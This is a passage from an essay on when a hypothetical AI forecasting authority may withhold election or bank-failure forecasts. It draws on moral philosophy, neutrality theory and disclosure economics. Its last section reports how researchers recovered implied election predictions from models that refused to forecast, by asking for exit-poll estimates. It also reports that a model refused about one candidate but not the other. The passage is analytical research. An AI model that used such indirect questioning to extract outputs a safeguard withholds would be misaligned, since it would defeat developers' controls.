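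But the distinction between doing and allowing harm may not apply to lost votes. *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, a philosophical paper about governments, notes that people usually apply it to particular interests, such as life and bodily integrity. A party has no comparable claim to votes it would lose if voters knew what its plan would cost. If an accurate forecast wrongs nobody, the special objection to doing harm does not count against publishing it.

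### Duties that come with an office

Some legal scholars doubt that governments can rely on the distinction between acts and omissions. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) suppose for the sake of argument that each execution deters some eighteen murders. They argue that a state without the death penalty could not then excuse its failure to prevent those murders as a mere omission. Their reason is that a government, unlike a private person, always has to choose among policies for regulating other people, and some set of criminal laws will be in force whatever it does.

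The point about omissions does not depend on the evidence on deterrence, which other scholars have strongly criticised. An AI authority always has a publication policy, and publishing nothing before elections is one option. James Comey was in a similar position in 2016, when keeping quiet about Clinton's emails would also have been a decision.

Levinson's *Personal Morality and Political Justice* gives a further reason to hold public bodies to a different standard. Many philosophers think people may give their own lives priority over the welfare of strangers because they have projects and attachments to pursue. A state has no personal projects or attachments. An AI authority presumably has none either, at least in its official role, so it can't excuse its silence by citing them. Levinson complains that American constitutional law nevertheless treats the state much like an ordinary person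 and seldom holds it responsible for harm it fails to prevent.

*Doing, Allowing, and the State* contains the most careful reply to Sunstein and Vermeule. It argues that they attack the distinction between acts and omissions, which differs from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A state has to act to avoid jailing innocent people, because it must pay for courts, rules and inspectors. But it still does harm when it jails an innocent person, and only allows harm when it fails to prevent a crime.

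The paper adds that holding an office strengthens both the duty to help and the duty not to harm. A firefighter on duty has a special responsibility to rescue people and not to hurt them, and she still may not run over one person to reach five who are drowning. By the same reasoning, the AI authority has more reason than a private forecaster to inform voters, but also more reason not to disrupt their election, so its office alone does not favour publication.

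This reply saves the distinction for public bodies but not premise 3, because *Doing, Allowing, and the State* accepts that a state's failures to help can also be wrongs. The authority's responsibility then depends on its mandate. If the law requires it to cost every party's plans, withholding the 2% is a breach of duty, however few votes it changes. If the law forbids it to publish during campaigns, the legislature is responsible for most of the consequences. A vague mandate is the hardest case, because the authority must decide how much it may withhold.

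It may also matter that the office-holder is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kamm thinks a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can. But reasons against doing harm that appeal to the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without subjective experience. An authority that withheld forecasts to avoid causing harm itself would therefore need to explain why it matters to anyone else whether the authority caused the harm.

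### Intended and foreseen effects

An authority could admit that its silence helps the government but say that it never meant to help. This defence relies on the distinction between intended and unintended effects, which is different from the distinction between doing and allowing. A man who lets a child drown to inherit the child's money intends the death, although he only allows it. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and hits a pedestrian may kill someone without intending to.

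*Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007) argues that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm has no moral significance of its own when a state acts. States may not have intentions at all. If a mind requires experience, and France has none, then France has no mind, but it may have one if suitable decision-making processes are enough. The paper suggests that people often decide first whether a state is responsible and then attribute an intention to it. People could do the same with an AI authority.

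The paper also considers which questions officials should ask, using the example of someone who knows how many people will die under each option and then asks how many of them he will personally kill. That question seems somewhat inappropriate from anyone, and particularly from a state. An authority that foresaw how its silence would affect the election, but asked only whether it intended that effect, would be open to the same criticism. An expert forecaster would also find it harder than most officials to claim that the effect was unforeseeable, although causal questions of this kind are among the hardest for present AI systems.

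A defender can reply that intentions matter because they predict behaviour. An authority that withheld the 2% to protect the government would probably also withhold the next awkward figure and publish one that embarrassed the opposition. An authority following a general rule would treat both figures the same way. Motives therefore matter when deciding whether to trust an authority, but they make little difference to voters in the current election, who hear only the government's 0.5% either way.

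Outsiders can't observe an institution's intentions directly. They can, however, check the reasons it gives and whether it treats rival parties alike.

### Neutrality of effect, justification and treatment

Political philosophers have long disagreed about what it would mean for a state to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, such as rival religions. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten distinguishes the intentions behind a policy, the policy itself and its likely effects, any of which a theory of neutrality can focus on. Political parties differ from religions because an election is supposed to make one party more successful than the others, but the distinction still helps in judging how an authority treats parties.

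A policy is neutral in effect if it makes no side more or less successful than its rivals, or if other policies make up the difference. Patten measures an idea's success by how many adherents it has and how easily they can live by it, adapting both measures from Joseph Raz. For a party, these might be its votes and its chances of carrying out its programme. Patten objects, following Will Kymlicka, that almost no policy is neutral in this sense. Even basic liberties have unequal effects, because boring and unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them.

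An AI authority that withholds a forecast can claim that its effect on politics is neutral only by comparison with a world in which it never forecasts. It also can't reliably offset its influence, because the evidence from elections does not establish which side a forecast helps.

A policy is neutral in justification if the fundamental reason for it does not depend on judging one side to be better. According to Patten, a similar concern led John Rawls to insist that comprehensive doctrines, such as whole religious or moral outlooks, should play no essential role in public justification. An authority that withholds forecasts can easily meet this standard by citing a rule that it publishes nothing in the six weeks before a vote, since that justification favours no party.

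A requirement that reasons be neutral may be too easy to meet. Patten imagines legislators who give the majority's religion official status because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, with no opinion on whether the religion is true. Their reason is neutral, but most people would still say that the state had favoured one religion. An AI authority could similarly withhold every forecast that might damage confidence in the public finances. This would mostly protect whichever party was in government, even though the rule doesn't mention any party.

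Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a state's policies to accommodate rival ideas equally. The state's contribution to each must be equal, but the results need not be. In his example, a town allows any group to book a field for team sports. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The softball players gain much more from the policy, but the town has treated both groups alike.

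He describes three ways for a state to achieve this, and each has an equivalent for the authority:

- It can keep out, as a state does when it separates itself from churches, and leave the costing of party plans to private economists.
- It can offer a general service that everyone values, like a fire brigade. The authority might publish its economic model so that anyone could test a plan with it.
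- It can provide comparable services to each side, by costing every party's plan with the same method and publishing the results on the same day.

Staying out of politics is the only form of neutrality that involves withholding forecasts, and it requires withholding them about every party's plans. An authority that published its forecast for the opposition's plan but withheld the one for the government's would fail to treat the parties neutrally, whatever its reasons.

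### A late hurricane warning and a tossed coin

Suppose a weather service learns on Sunday that a hurricane has a 40% chance of striking a coastal city on Wednesday, the day after an election for governor. A warning would keep some residents away from the polls and remind others that the governor has cut spending on flood defences. The service wants to stay out of politics, so it waits until voting has ended. If the hurricane would kill 100 people after a late warning and 50 after an early one, the delay causes 20 more deaths on average.

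Nearly everyone would hold the weather service responsible for the deaths, even though it can claim to be neutral in justification, since its reason favours no candidate, and in treatment, since it would have done the same under any governor. It has also made nobody worse off than if it never issued warnings. If the argument for silence were sound, it would excuse the service too, so at least one of the argument's premises must be wrong. The delay may not even be politically neutral, because it spares the governor from facing voters who know that a hurricane is coming.

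One possible answer is that the service did wrong by letting people die, which is a different fault from influencing an election. That answer is correct but incomplete. Patten regards neutrality as a weighty reason that other considerations can outweigh, and saving lives is an obvious candidate. A hurricane warning, like an earthquake advisory, can't cause what it predicts. The example shows that an authority can do wrong by staying silent, but not that it must publish its forecast of who will win an election.

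An AI authority could toss a coin to decide whether to publish each sensitive forecast. No preference between parties could affect the result, and if people knew about the coin and trusted it, they could not infer what a forecast was from the fact that it was withheld.

The coin does less to equalise effects. Suppose that publishing the 2% forecast would reduce the government's chance of winning from 30% to 26%. Before the toss, its average chance is 28%, so the coin only halves the forecast's expected effect. After the toss, the chance is either 26% or 30%, and the authority knew in advance which result would suit which party. The effects might even out over a hundred forecasts if half were awkward for each side, but they can't in a campaign with a single damaging figure.

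DeVries (2020) rejects the kind of neutrality that Patten defends but accepts a form based on lotteries under limited conditions. Lotteries seem fairest when rivals have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. If the authority had time to cost only one party's plan before the election, it could fairly choose the plan by tossing a coin. But once a costing exists, every voter can have it, so there is nothing to ration. The authority would also have to explain why it tossed a coin to decide whether to publish.

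### The tax plan

In the worked case, suppose the opposition also has a tax plan. The opposition says its plan will add 0.3% of GDP to the deficit, while the authority forecasts 0.4%. If the authority withholds both forecasts, the government still benefits from a 1.5-point understatement and the opposition from a 0.1-point one. If it publishes both, the government probably loses more support than the opposition. Both policies affect the parties unequally, but either can be neutral in justification and treatment. Under those two standards, the authority may publish both forecasts or neither, but may not single out one party.

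To choose between them, the authority has to consider what its neutrality is for. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that a state adopts it for the sake of something more basic. In an election, the more basic aim is presumably to let voters choose the government they want. The tax forecast serves that aim because it concerns what voters would get if they supported the plan. The forecast that the government has a 30% chance of winning doesn't contain that information, and publishing it may reduce turnout. The authority therefore has a stronger case for withholding the election forecast than the tax forecast, although a voter who wants to vote tactically might disagree.

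Whether withholding the 2% figure counts as political influence depends mainly on the authority's duties and past practice. If the authority has never costed a party's plan and has no legal duty to do so, the argument for silence is most plausible. If it has such a duty, or has costed plans at earlier elections, its silence lets the government keep votes it would have lost had the authority published as usual, and the authority is accountable for that. Publishing in week seven would not repair the omission, because people would already have voted. The date on the forecast might also show that it had been ready before the vote.

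## What people infer when an expected forecast does not appear

If the AI authority withholds its costing of the tax plan, voters hear only the government's figure of 0.5% of GDP. But voters who expected a costing may wonder why the authority hasn't published one, and an obvious explanation is that it found something awkward. Economists have studied inferences like this since the early 1980s, mostly using sellers and company managers as examples.

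### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain what buyers infer when a seller withholds information. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and buyers know that he knows. He may be vague or say nothing, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples later. If he says nothing, buyers can infer that the box is empty, because if it held three apples, for example, he would have earned more by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they can infer that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, and he does best by revealing the exact number.

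Economists call this process unravelling, and it also happens with forecasts about banks. Suppose depositors know that the authority has a forecast for every bank and wants to keep them calm. Its private forecasts put a bank's chance of failure at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, each equally common.

1. The authority publishes the 2% and 5% forecasts and withholds the others. Depositors at a bank without a published forecast put its risk at 23%, the average of 10%, 20% and 40%.
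2. That estimate is too high for the 10% banks, so the authority publishes their forecasts as well. The average for the remaining banks rises to 30%.
3. The 20% banks now look worse than they are, so the authority publishes their forecasts too. Only the 40% banks remain, and depositors know that a missing forecast means 40%.

The private forecast for the weak bank in the worked case is a 10% risk of failure. Publishing it would raise the risk to 14%. If depositors inferred 23% from silence, and reacted as they would to a published 23%, the risk would be 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.233, or 26%. Silence keeps the risk at 10% only if depositors don't notice that a forecast is missing.

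Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. He can always reveal everything, so his chosen report never leaves buyers with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. Buyers who understand his strategy are also right on average, so they could overrate the product in some cases only if they underrated it in others. Since they never underrate it, they never overrate it either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

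The same reasoning applies to vague forecasts. If the authority announced that a bank's risk was "below 20%", depositors would ask why it hadn't said "below 15%". If it saw the forecast and then chose to publish Heitzig's range of 10% to 50%, they would have reason to assume the risk was 50%. His proposal avoids this because a rule sets the range in advance.

Buyers can be less suspicious of omissions if they have time for only some of the data. Milgrom shows that the salesman may then report only the most favourable items, as many as buyers can take in, and that buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst item he reported. Suppose a weekly bulletin has room for ten banks, and depositors expect the authority to list the safest. A bank's absence then implies only that it is no safer than the least safe bank listed, so it may still be sound.

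A probability is harder to check than a number of apples, because a bank's failure does not refute a forecast that gave it a 10% chance of failing. But unravelling requires only that depositors believe the authority reports the forecasts it holds. A secure log of its forecasts could confirm that it does.

### When unravelling stops

Grossman's argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller is informed. Milgrom likewise assumed that buyers could detect concealment, and did not explore the case where they can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises it, is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information.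 They then can't tell a manager who is withholding information from one who has none, so unravelling stops early.

To see where this process stops, suppose there are 100 banks, with the same five levels of risk, and the authority has forecasts for only half of them. The 50 banks without forecasts have an average risk of 15.4%. If the authority withholds its forecasts for ten 20% banks and ten 40% banks, the 70 banks without a published forecast have an average risk of 19.6%. Publishing a 20% forecast would then worry depositors slightly more than no forecast would, so the authority has no reason to publish it. If the authority had forecasts for 90 banks, it would publish the 20% forecasts and withhold only the 40% ones. Depositors would then infer that a bank without a published forecast has a 31% risk.

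In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye considers investors who may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it.

Dye's condition protects an AI authority less than it protects a company manager. A manager may plausibly not know this year's earnings yet, but it isn't plausible that an AI system that forecasts within minutes and revises its forecasts daily hasn't looked at one of the country's largest banks. It might be plausible if the law barred the system from forecasting individual bank failures and outsiders could inspect its records.

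The earnings forecasts that Dye considered resemble the tax forecast more than the bank forecast, because publishing them doesn't change what they predict.

The cost of publishing can also stop unravelling. If publishing is expensive, a sender withholds all news below a certain standard, not only the worst. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) considers firms whose information and disclosure costs are both private, so outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or high costs. An AI authority might stay silent because it expected a lawsuit. But the main danger of publishing a forecast for the weak bank is that it might start a run. A reassuring forecast would not start one, so an authority that gave this reason for its silence would be admitting that the forecast was alarming.

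Delay is harder to interpret than permanent silence. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that when evidence is undated, a sender may hold back even good evidence for a time, since receivers can't tell old evidence from new. Requiring timestamps can therefore get information to receivers sooner. If the authority's forecasts were undated, depositors could suppose it was silent because it was saving a reassuring forecast for later. Dating the forecasts would remove that explanation.

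Silence may also mean that the authority's information is stale. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models agents who can pay to certify how recent their observations are, and only those with sufficiently fresh observations do so. Stale information could plausibly explain silence from an office that surveys banks once a year, but not from one that updates its forecasts every day.

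### How much people learn from silence

The inference is easiest to calculate if there are only two kinds of forecast, alarming and reassuring. Suppose the public thinks a forecast for the bank has a 20% chance of being alarming, and believes that the authority publishes every reassuring forecast and withholds every alarming one. Let u be the chance that the authority has no forecast.

Of 1,000 such banks, 200 deserve an alarming forecast and 800 a reassuring one. If u is 0.1, the authority has no forecast for 100 banks, 20 of them alarming cases and 80 reassuring. It withholds the 180 alarming forecasts it has and publishes the 720 reassuring ones. That leaves 280 banks without a published forecast, and 200 of them, or 71%, are alarming cases. For any u, the probability of an alarming case given silence is 0.2 / (u + 0.2(1 − u)).

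| Chance that the authority has no forecast (u) | Probability of an alarming case, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 0% | 100% |

The better informed people think an AI authority is, the more they infer when it doesn't publish an expected forecast. Its reputation therefore makes its forecasts hard to hide as well as dangerous to publish.

The probability that a bank without a published forecast is an alarming case stays low only if the authority is also silent about many banks that deserve a reassuring forecast. It may be silent about these banks because it has no forecast for them or because it withholds reassuring forecasts too. If it publishes nothing, whatever its forecasts show, 200 of the 1,000 banks without a published forecast are alarming cases, so the probability stays at 20%, even if everyone knows that the authority has a forecast for every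 bank.

*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models two forecasters and a platform that can show one of them her colleague's forecast before she revises her own. If the platform never shows it, she learns nothing from the platform's silence. If the platform sometimes reveals agreement but never disagreement, silence is evidence that her colleague may have disagreed, and this evidence is stronger the more often the platform reveals agreement. Similarly, the more reassuring forecasts an AI authority publishes about sound banks, the more worrying its silence about a weak one becomes.

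Lukyanov's platform uses this effect deliberately, to make forecasters more willing to act on evidence that contradicts their first opinion. The benefit is small. In one illustration, the best policy produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, complete secrecy can be better than selective feedback.

*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models an auditor who chooses which findings to reveal to a manager. The manager takes the auditor's silence into account when writing a report. By revealing high values, the auditor makes silence a sign of lower ones and moves the report closer to the one the auditor wants.

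An AI authority could likewise reverse the meaning of its silence by publishing every alarming forecast and withholding every reassuring one. With u at 0.1, 820 of the 1,000 banks would have no published forecast, and only 20 of those (2.4%) would be alarming cases. Japan's earthquake advisories work roughly like this, since a week without an advisory is probably an ordinary one. But this rule would require the authority to publish the bank forecasts most likely to start a run.

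### Opposite conclusions about an election

Depositors agree on which forecasts are bad news for a bank, but in an election, news that is bad for one party is good for the other, and voters may disagree about which party the authority favours.

Suppose that everyone starts by thinking that a forecast is equally likely to show the government losing or winning. Opposition supporters believe that the authority favours the government. They think it would withhold a forecast that the government was losing 80% of the time, but one that it was winning only 20% of the time. When no forecast appears, they infer that the probability of a losing forecast is

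(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Government supporters believe that the authority favours the opposition, so they reverse the two rates of withholding and infer a probability of only 20%. Both camps have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same missing forecast, and each has concluded that its own side is probably ahead. If they suspected less biased rates of withholding, say 60% and 40%, the two camps would infer probabilities of 60% and 40%. A voter who thought the authority withheld both kinds of forecast equally often would stay at 50%.

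Milgrom's result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that buyers have correct beliefs about the salesman's strategy, and the two camps can't both be right about the authority. The camps might correct their beliefs if they could see at every election which forecasts the authority had withheld. But national elections are years apart, and if the authority never releases its old forecasts, the camps have nothing to learn from.

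Silence might reduce turnout more than publication would. In Westwood and colleagues' voting game, voting fell more the further the forecast was from even odds. If the two camps treat 80% and 20% as the odds of the government losing, both are 30 points from even odds. On the same trend, turnout would fall by about 5 points, compared with 3.4 if the authority published its 30% forecast. This is a rough guide, because players in the game saw a probability rather than having to infer one, and real voters also see polls.

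Publishing the 30% forecast might not make the two camps agree. Government supporters who think the authority is biased could dismiss the figure as propaganda. But they would know what the authority had claimed, and after several elections anyone could check whether its forecasts had been biased towards one party.

### Experiments with withheld information

Real people may be less suspicious than the people in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling with a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed.

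Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback.

This example with invented numbers shows how trusting receivers let senders keep secrets. Suppose a sender holds a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and earns more the higher the receiver guesses. If senders reveal 3, 4 and 5 but hide 1 and 2, receivers should guess 1.5 on average after silence. A receiver who ignored the silence would guess 3. If receivers guess 2.2 on average, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. Unravelling then stops, even though every receiver knows that the sender has a number.

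This laboratory evidence supports withholding better than anything in the theory does. If depositors resemble the receivers, an authority that withholds only alarming forecasts may frighten them much less than the calculation implies, even when they know that it has a forecast. However, a player in a laboratory has to notice without help that silence is significant, while newspapers would report that a bank was missing from the authority's list. A bank run can also start without most depositors making the inference. If one in ten infers that the bank is in trouble and withdraws, the queue outside may alarm the rest.

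The tenth who are sceptical are also unlikely to be a random sample. Professional lenders have more reason than households to ask why a forecast is missing, and Northern Rock's money-market funding had dried up before most savers noticed anything. If silence misleads only trusting depositors, the sceptics have time to withdraw their money first.

Trust might not last either. Each time the authority released an old forecast, or somebody leaked one, the public would learn what the authority had withheld. Jin and colleagues found that many receivers needed this kind of repeated feedback.

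### Silence as evidence and silence as a message

People can learn something from a missing forecast even if the authority didn't mean to tell them anything. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished this kind of meaning from what a speaker means. Spots may mean that a child has measles without the child meaning anything by them. A speaker means something by an act if she intends it to affect what her audience believes and intends the audience to recognise that intention. Depositors who conclude that a missing forecast is probably alarming use the silence as evidence, as a doctor uses the spots.

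Silence can also be a message in Grice's sense. McGinn, in *Silence and Speech*, gives the example of two people who agree that if one of them is silent at a certain time, it will mean she wants to leave. If an AI authority announced that any bank without a forecast by noon on Friday was sound, its silence about a bank up to that deadline would be a message of this kind.

Tanesini (2017), in *Eloquent Silences*, argues that silence can be an illocution, an act such as promising or refusing that a person performs by communicating. She observes that people increasingly use silence to protest or resist, and that an eloquent silence does not usually express acceptance. Klieber, in *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, criticises a view she attributes to Goldberg, that an audience may normally expect a person who stays silent not to be rejecting what was said. On that view, if the government announces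 that its tax plan will cost 0.5% of GDP and the authority says nothing, voters may assume that the authority doesn't dispute the figure. Someone who reasons like Grossman's buyers would infer that the authority disputes it.

The AI authority would rarely be completely silent. It might publish forecasts for nineteen banks and leave out the twentieth. Kurzon, in *Thematic silence as a speech act*, calls this thematic silence. His example is a politician who gives an interview but avoids an embarrassing topic that has recently been in the news. Listeners can easily identify the missing topic because they expected to hear about it.

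How the authority can respond to a damaging inference depends on whether people treat the missing forecast as a message or as evidence. If they have misunderstood a message, the authority can explain what it meant. But if depositors think that it withholds alarming forecasts, saying "we meant nothing by it" won't reassure them, because their inference doesn't depend on what it meant. They need evidence that the authority also withholds reassuring forecasts.

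Klieber notes that silence also gives an authority deniability. An authority that wanted depositors to leave a bank could omit its expected forecast, wait for them to infer that the bank was in trouble, and truthfully say that it had made no statement about the bank. If the authority had foreseen that inference and relied on it, calling the silence mere evidence rather than a statement would be a poor excuse.

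The opposite mistake is to find a message where there is none. *Silencing Conversational Silences* points out that people may misinterpret an enforced silence as communicative. If the law stopped the authority from publishing anything in the six weeks before an election, its silence would be no evidence about the forecast, since it would have been silent whatever the forecast was. Voters who hadn't heard of the law might still think the authority was protesting against the government or protecting it.

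### "Neither confirm nor deny"

A journalist might ask the authority directly whether it has an alarming forecast for the bank. Intelligence agencies asked about secret operations often reply that they can "neither confirm nor deny" them. American lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The reply can conceal both whether information exists and what it contains. Replying "We have a forecast but won't publish it" would conceal less, because depositors would then know that a forecast exists.

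A "neither confirm nor deny" reply protects a secret only if the authority also gives it when it has nothing to hide. Suppose a journalist asks about each of twenty banks. If the authority answers "no concerns" for sixteen and "neither confirm nor deny" for four, the journalist can infer that those four are weak. People may make the same kind of guess when a chatbot answers some questions about an election but refuses similar ones.

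The earlier formula also applies here, with u now the share of reassuring forecasts for which the authority gives the reply. If it always gives the reply for alarming forecasts and gives it for half of the reassuring ones, the chance that the forecast is alarming after such a reply is 33%. If it gives the reply for only a tenth of the reassuring ones, the chance is 71%. The chance stays at 20% only if the authority gives the same reply every time.

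The public also has to believe that the authority follows this rule. Suppose depositors know that the authority has a forecast for every bank, and they think there is a 90% chance that it never comments on any bank and a 10% chance that it withholds only alarming forecasts. If it refuses to comment on a bank, their estimate of the chance that the bank's forecast is alarming rises from 20% to about 22%. If they think the two policies are equally likely, it rises to 33%. Slight distrust therefore does little harm, but a single published reassurance would show that the authority sometimes comments.

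Suppose a false rumour starts about a sound bank, and the authority could stop a run by publishing its forecast of a 1% chance of failure. If it publishes, it will have no safe answer when the next rumour concerns a weak bank, because a high forecast could start a run and silence would suggest that the forecast was high. If it stays silent to keep its other forecasts secret, the sound bank might fail. A timetable fixed in advance might avoid this choice for routine forecasts, but not for forecasts needed to answer a sudden rumour.

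The authority would have to refuse to give odds in every election, whoever was ahead. If both camps believed that it followed this rule, neither could infer anything about the current forecast from its absence. The authority would also have to refuse requests for other figures that reveal the odds, such as a deficit forecast that doesn't assume a particular winner.

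## What AI systems have revealed while declining to predict elections

Many AI models refused to predict the 2024 American presidential election, presumably because their developers had trained them to refuse. But they answered plenty of related questions, so researchers could check whether those answers implied a prediction.

These models are only loosely comparable to an AI authority, since none of them held an office and nobody had good reason to prefer their forecasts to a polling average. A model that refuses to predict may also have no forecast to withhold. Still, an authority that declined to give election odds would face the same kind of indirect questioning, probably from many more people.

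### Recovering a forecast from other answers

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put 12,606 questions to 12 models, most of them daily, from July 23rd to November 12th 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for instance with "I am a Republican" in front of it. They reached the models through APIs, the interfaces developers use to build AI into their products. Chatbot apps often have extra safeguards, so ordinary users may have met more refusals than the researchers did.

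Many models did not predict who would win, and they also tended not to compare the candidates. When they were asked which candidate was the most honest, the weakest or the most divisive, "other" or "unsure" received more than 40% of the total score for every trait tested.

To get around the refusals, Cen and colleagues asked the models to predict exit polls by estimating how all voters would answer a question and how Kamala Harris's, Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's voters would each answer it. (Biden had left the race, but models without internet access lacked that information.) If everybody votes for one of the candidates, the figure for all voters must be an average of the figures for each candidate's voters, weighted by the candidates' shares of the vote. Anyone with these figures can therefore calculate the shares.

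Here is an example with two candidates and invented numbers. Suppose a model declines to name a winner but predicts that 70% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 40% of all voters will be satisfied with the federal government. If h is Harris's share of the vote, then 70h + 20(1 − h) = 40, so h = 0.4, and the model's answers imply that Trump will win 60% to 40%. If the same model also predicts that 80% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 56% of all voters will call climate change important, the same calculation gives Harris 60% of the vote.

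The researchers' own calculation combined all the possible answers to a question and all the days up to the election, and looked for vote shares that fitted them. The results for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, were about as inconsistent as the invented ones. The implied electorate resembled Harris's and Biden's voters for questions about education, immigration and climate change, but Trump's voters for questions about the federal government and Harris herself.

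No possible vote shares could have produced some of the answers. GPT-4o predicted that the proportion of all voters expecting life to be better for the next generation would be lower than the proportion among Harris, Trump or Biden voters, but an average can't be lower than every number that goes into it.

GPT-4o refused to predict the election, but its answers to different exit-poll questions implied different winners. Depending on which question he used, a journalist could have reported that GPT-4o had a hidden forecast of a win for either candidate. A direct answer might have been no more accurate, but it would have given people a single figure to compare with the result.

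Refusing to predict an election would protect an AI authority less than it protected GPT-4o. The method failed to recover vote shares from GPT-4o's answers to exit-poll questions because the answers contradicted one another. A good forecaster's answers should agree, so each would point to roughly the same vote shares. Recovering them would be almost as easy as recovering the government's 30% chance of winning from two forecasts of the deficit. To keep its election forecast private, the authority would also have to withhold its forecasts of what different groups of voters think.

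### A change that nobody has explained

Cen and colleagues also measured how far each model's daily answers differed in meaning from its average answer. On September 3rd 2024, the answers of several GPT models and several of Anthropic's Claude models shifted and did not shift back. The change was prominent in answers about predictions and exit polls, but not in answers about how the election worked. The answers of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not shift.

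News about the campaign can't explain the shift, because these models had no internet access. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible. A known update explains a similar jump in GPT-4o's answers in early October, but no known update explains the one on September 3rd, and the researchers had requested a fixed version of two of the Claude models throughout. It would be a strange coincidence if two rival companies had changed their safeguards on the same day. A change in the researchers' own software could have affected both companies' models at once, but that makes it hard to explain why Gemini's answers didn't shift too.

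When asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered before September 3rd that accurate prediction was "not possible". Its wording then changed slightly, and it typically apologised and said it could not predict results "with any certainty". Neither refusal alone would tell a reader anything about the election, but someone who saw both might wonder what had happened between them.

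People would watch an AI authority's refusals much more closely. If the wording changed two months before an election, some would suspect that the forecast had changed, even if the cause was a routine software update. The authority could reduce this suspicion by giving the same reply every time and announcing its updates in advance.

Later in September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals also began to include more information. On September 24th it declined to predict the vote by income group. The next day it declined again, but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican. Although it refused to forecast how people would vote, it had meanwhile predicted that 42% of voters in the exit polls would view Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably.

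### Refusing for Harris but not for Trump

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared these predictions of favourability with five polls from 2024. They excluded models that gave no usable percentages, which removed Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, from the comparison for Harris but not for Trump. When asked about Harris, the model often replied that it aimed "to avoid making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes".

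That reason favours neither candidate, but it applied equally to Trump, so the refusal treated the two unequally. Parikh and colleagues suggest that refusals may depend on the candidate or on details of the prompt. Nothing indicates that anyone at Anthropic intended the difference, and one small model's behaviour on one type of question is weak evidence. But it shows that a system can treat candidates unequally without a policy of doing so, and that people may not notice until an outsider asks about both candidates.

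It is unclear which candidate Claude 3 Haiku's refusal helped. All nine models that answered the question about Harris overestimated her popularity. Their median prediction was that about 60% of voters would view her favourably, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o predicted more than 80%. The errors for Trump were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Internet access did not reliably improve the predictions. If Claude 3 Haiku would have made the same mistake about Harris, its refusal withheld an overestimate of her popularity.

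Some models refused to answer, and Parikh and colleagues point out that those that did answer may be the ones most likely to give confident numbers. The average forecast might therefore have been different if every model had answered.

### What remains when some systems refuse

A small test of policy forecasts shows how this can matter politically. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis asked models to write a scene set in January 2026 in which a Federal Reserve economist reviews the previous year's data. Harris had won the election in some versions and Trump in others. Earlier work by Van Pham and Scott Cunningham had suggested that ChatGPT predicts better when it tells a story set in the future than when it answers directly.

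Ghenis ran each model 500 times for each measure. Claude and Gemini refused to make political predictions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, all predicted better results under Harris than under Trump. GPT-4o put GDP per person $388 higher under her, and Grok put it $802 higher. Grok also predicted a much larger advantage for her in reducing poverty.

On average, GPT-4o and Grok estimated that a Harris victory would be worth about $595 a person. If Claude and Gemini had answered and found no difference between the candidates, the average of the four would have been about $298. If they had found a larger advantage for Harris than the other two did, the average would have risen. Because they refused, nobody knows what they would have found. Readers saw only forecasts that favored Harris, which may have made the agreement look stronger than it was.

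The refusals may still have been sensible. Ghenis knew of no study that had checked the accuracy of such forecasts, and nobody can check the Harris half of each comparison, because she never took office. Readers lose little when a poor forecaster refuses, but an AI authority's refusal leaves them to rely on forecasters they trust less.

### Company policies for the 2026 midterms

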